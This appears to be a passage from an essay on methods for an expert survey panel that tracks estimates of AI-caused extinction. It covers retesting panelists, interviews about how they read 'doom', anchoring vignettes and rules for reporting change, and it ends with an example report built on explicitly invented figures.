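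Finding "no significant difference" doesn't prove that an edit had no effect on answers either. In 2023 AI Impacts added an example about bias to its definition of AI safety research, and gave the old version to some respondents and the new one to others. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant, so Grace and colleagues combined all 1,329 answers. That was reasonable for a question about research priorities, but the 95% interval extends to about 0.14 standard deviations, and a difference of that size in p(doom) would be around three percentage points.

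Small panels could test new wordings on a larger group first, such as the thousands of authors AI Impacts contacts. This would catch bad questions, but the size of a wording effect might differ between the two groups. Smith cites research showing that the wording of the question about drug addiction affected conservatives more than other people. AI safety researchers, who have long argued about what disempowerment means, could easily react to a new definition differently from other AI researchers. For a field of a few hundred people, it seems best to spend a year testing the questionnaire on outsiders and then keep it unchanged for as long as possible.

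### Asking again after two weeks

The organizers can measure random error by retesting some panelists after a short gap.

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when the same two-option question was repeated within a single survey. People answering by coin flip would have changed 50% of the time. In four experiments, better wording made no significant difference to this instability. Clearer wording may remove a bias that affects everyone, but wanting steadier answers is a weak reason to edit a question. Jenke and King recommend asking the most important question twice in every survey.

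Most of their questions asked people to choose between two complicated profiles, which are easy to forget. In an earlier study with 9,472 respondents, nobody mentioned seeing a repeat. A panelist who answers "10%" to a p(doom) question is much more likely to remember it. Waiting two weeks before the retest helps people forget, but it also leaves time for news to change their minds. A retest in September 2026 could have reached some people before Jacob Coxon's resignation and others after it. The people who return for the retest may also have steadier views than those who don't.

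Suppose 100 randomly chosen panelists repeat items 1 and 2 after two quiet weeks, and the differences between their two answers have an SD of 8 points. A single person's answer has to move by about 1.96 × 8 ≈ 16 points between waves before random error becomes an unlikely explanation. For the whole panel, the variance of the changes over a year was 14.5² ≈ 210, and random error accounts for 8² = 64 of that, or about 30%. The rest comes from changes in people's beliefs and in how they read the question, which a retest can't separate. The organizers should also calculate this separately for low and high answers, because someone who says 1% has less room to waver than someone who says 50%.

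Jenke and King also suggest asking people how preoccupied they were with their own worries just before the survey. Very preoccupied people gave a different answer to the repeated question 13 percentage points more often than people who weren't preoccupied at all. Asking this would help explain noisy answers, but leaving out very preoccupied people would change whom the results describe.

### Finding out what "doom" meant to them

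If a panelist starts to count life under friendly AIs as doom, her answers will still pass every coherence check. The most direct way to detect this change is to ask her which outcomes she had in mind.

After each wave, an interviewer could call 30 randomly chosen panelists and ask which futures they had counted when answering the bridge question. Similar research into how people understood survey questions uncovered the new meaning of "layoff". If a fifth of the panel has adopted a new reading, the chance that all 30 interviews miss it is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. The interviews would give only a rough estimate of how common the reading is. If six of the 30 panelists have adopted it, the share of the whole panel could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

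Interviewees may make up a tidy explanation for a number they chose on instinct. An hour-long interview may also change how a person answers the next year, so each wave needs new interviewees, and the analyst should check whether the results change when people interviewed in earlier waves are excluded.

A cheaper method, which can cover the whole panel, is to end the questionnaire with short descriptions of five futures, including friendly AI rule and a permanent human dictatorship, and ask panelists to mark the ones they counted when answering the bridge question. If 30% mark friendly AI rule in one wave and 50% in the next, a broader reading of the question may explain part of any rise in the mean answer. Because the list may itself teach people a broader definition, the organizers could show it to only the same half of the panel each time and compare the two halves' later answers to the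 bridge question.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can use public records to check what people say about voting, which *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) gives as an example of an outside standard for survey answers. No such record exists for beliefs about extinction. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced a substitute in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, in which respondents rate hypothetical people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Their ratings of the hypothetical people show how they use the scale.

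Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives an example from health research. Respondents say how much difficulty they have moving around, then answer the same question about Paul, an athlete who runs 20 kilometers twice a week. Someone who says even Paul has mild difficulty probably means less by "mild" than other people do.

A p(doom) version could be: "Dana would be astonished if AI caused human extinction before 2100, but does not think it impossible. What probability would Dana give?" The economist who used to write 10% for anything astonishing has learned to write 2%. His answers for himself and for Dana both fall from 10% to 2%, so he is as worried as Dana in both waves. If his own answer had stayed at 10% while his answer for Dana fell to 2%, he would have become more worried without changing his number.

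This works only if panelists use percentages the same way for Dana as for themselves, and understand Dana's attitude the same way each time. The first assumption could fail if a panelist picks a percentage for Dana that fits the wording of the description but takes her own answer from a forecasting model. The second could fail if, after a year of alarming news, "astonished" suggests a more stubborn skeptic than before. A vignette therefore needs more than a plausible story, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

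Vignettes also don't measure what people count as doom. They are probably most useful in polls of the public that use labels such as "somewhat likely". They are worth trying at the end of an expert panel's questionnaire, but the organizers shouldn't use them to correct the main results until a retest shows that panelists rate Dana consistently.

### Reporting a change

Even a good panel can mislead people if its organizers publish only two averages. They should follow a few rules:

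- Report each wording separately. A chart should have one line per wording, with both lines present in the wave that used both, and no line should join an old wording to a new one.
- Lead with the people who answered in both waves. Say how many went up, went down and stayed the same, and give the change in the mean, the median and the share who answered at least 10%. Report what the people who dropped out had said.
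- Give a 95% interval for every average change, and use the retest to say how far one person's answer moves by chance.
- List what stayed the same and what didn't, including the order of the questions, the payment and the time of year, much as Kestin and Soares listed how their survey differed from AI Impacts'.
- If the comparison fails, leave it out. The national reading assessment still omitted its 1986 results when it published trends in 1990, according to Rothman.

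A report on two waves of a 340-person panel, with invented numbers, might then read:

"Among the 300 people who answered both times, the mean probability of human extinction caused by AI before 2100 rose by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.1), from 12.0% in March 2027 to 14.5% in March 2028. The median stayed at 5%. Ninety people gave a higher answer, 55 a lower one and 155 the same one. The 40 people who left the panel had averaged 11% in 2027. In a two-week retest, the differences between each person's two answers had a standard deviation of 8 points. The wording, definitions, question order, response format and payment were the same in both waves, but the deadline was one year closer in the second."
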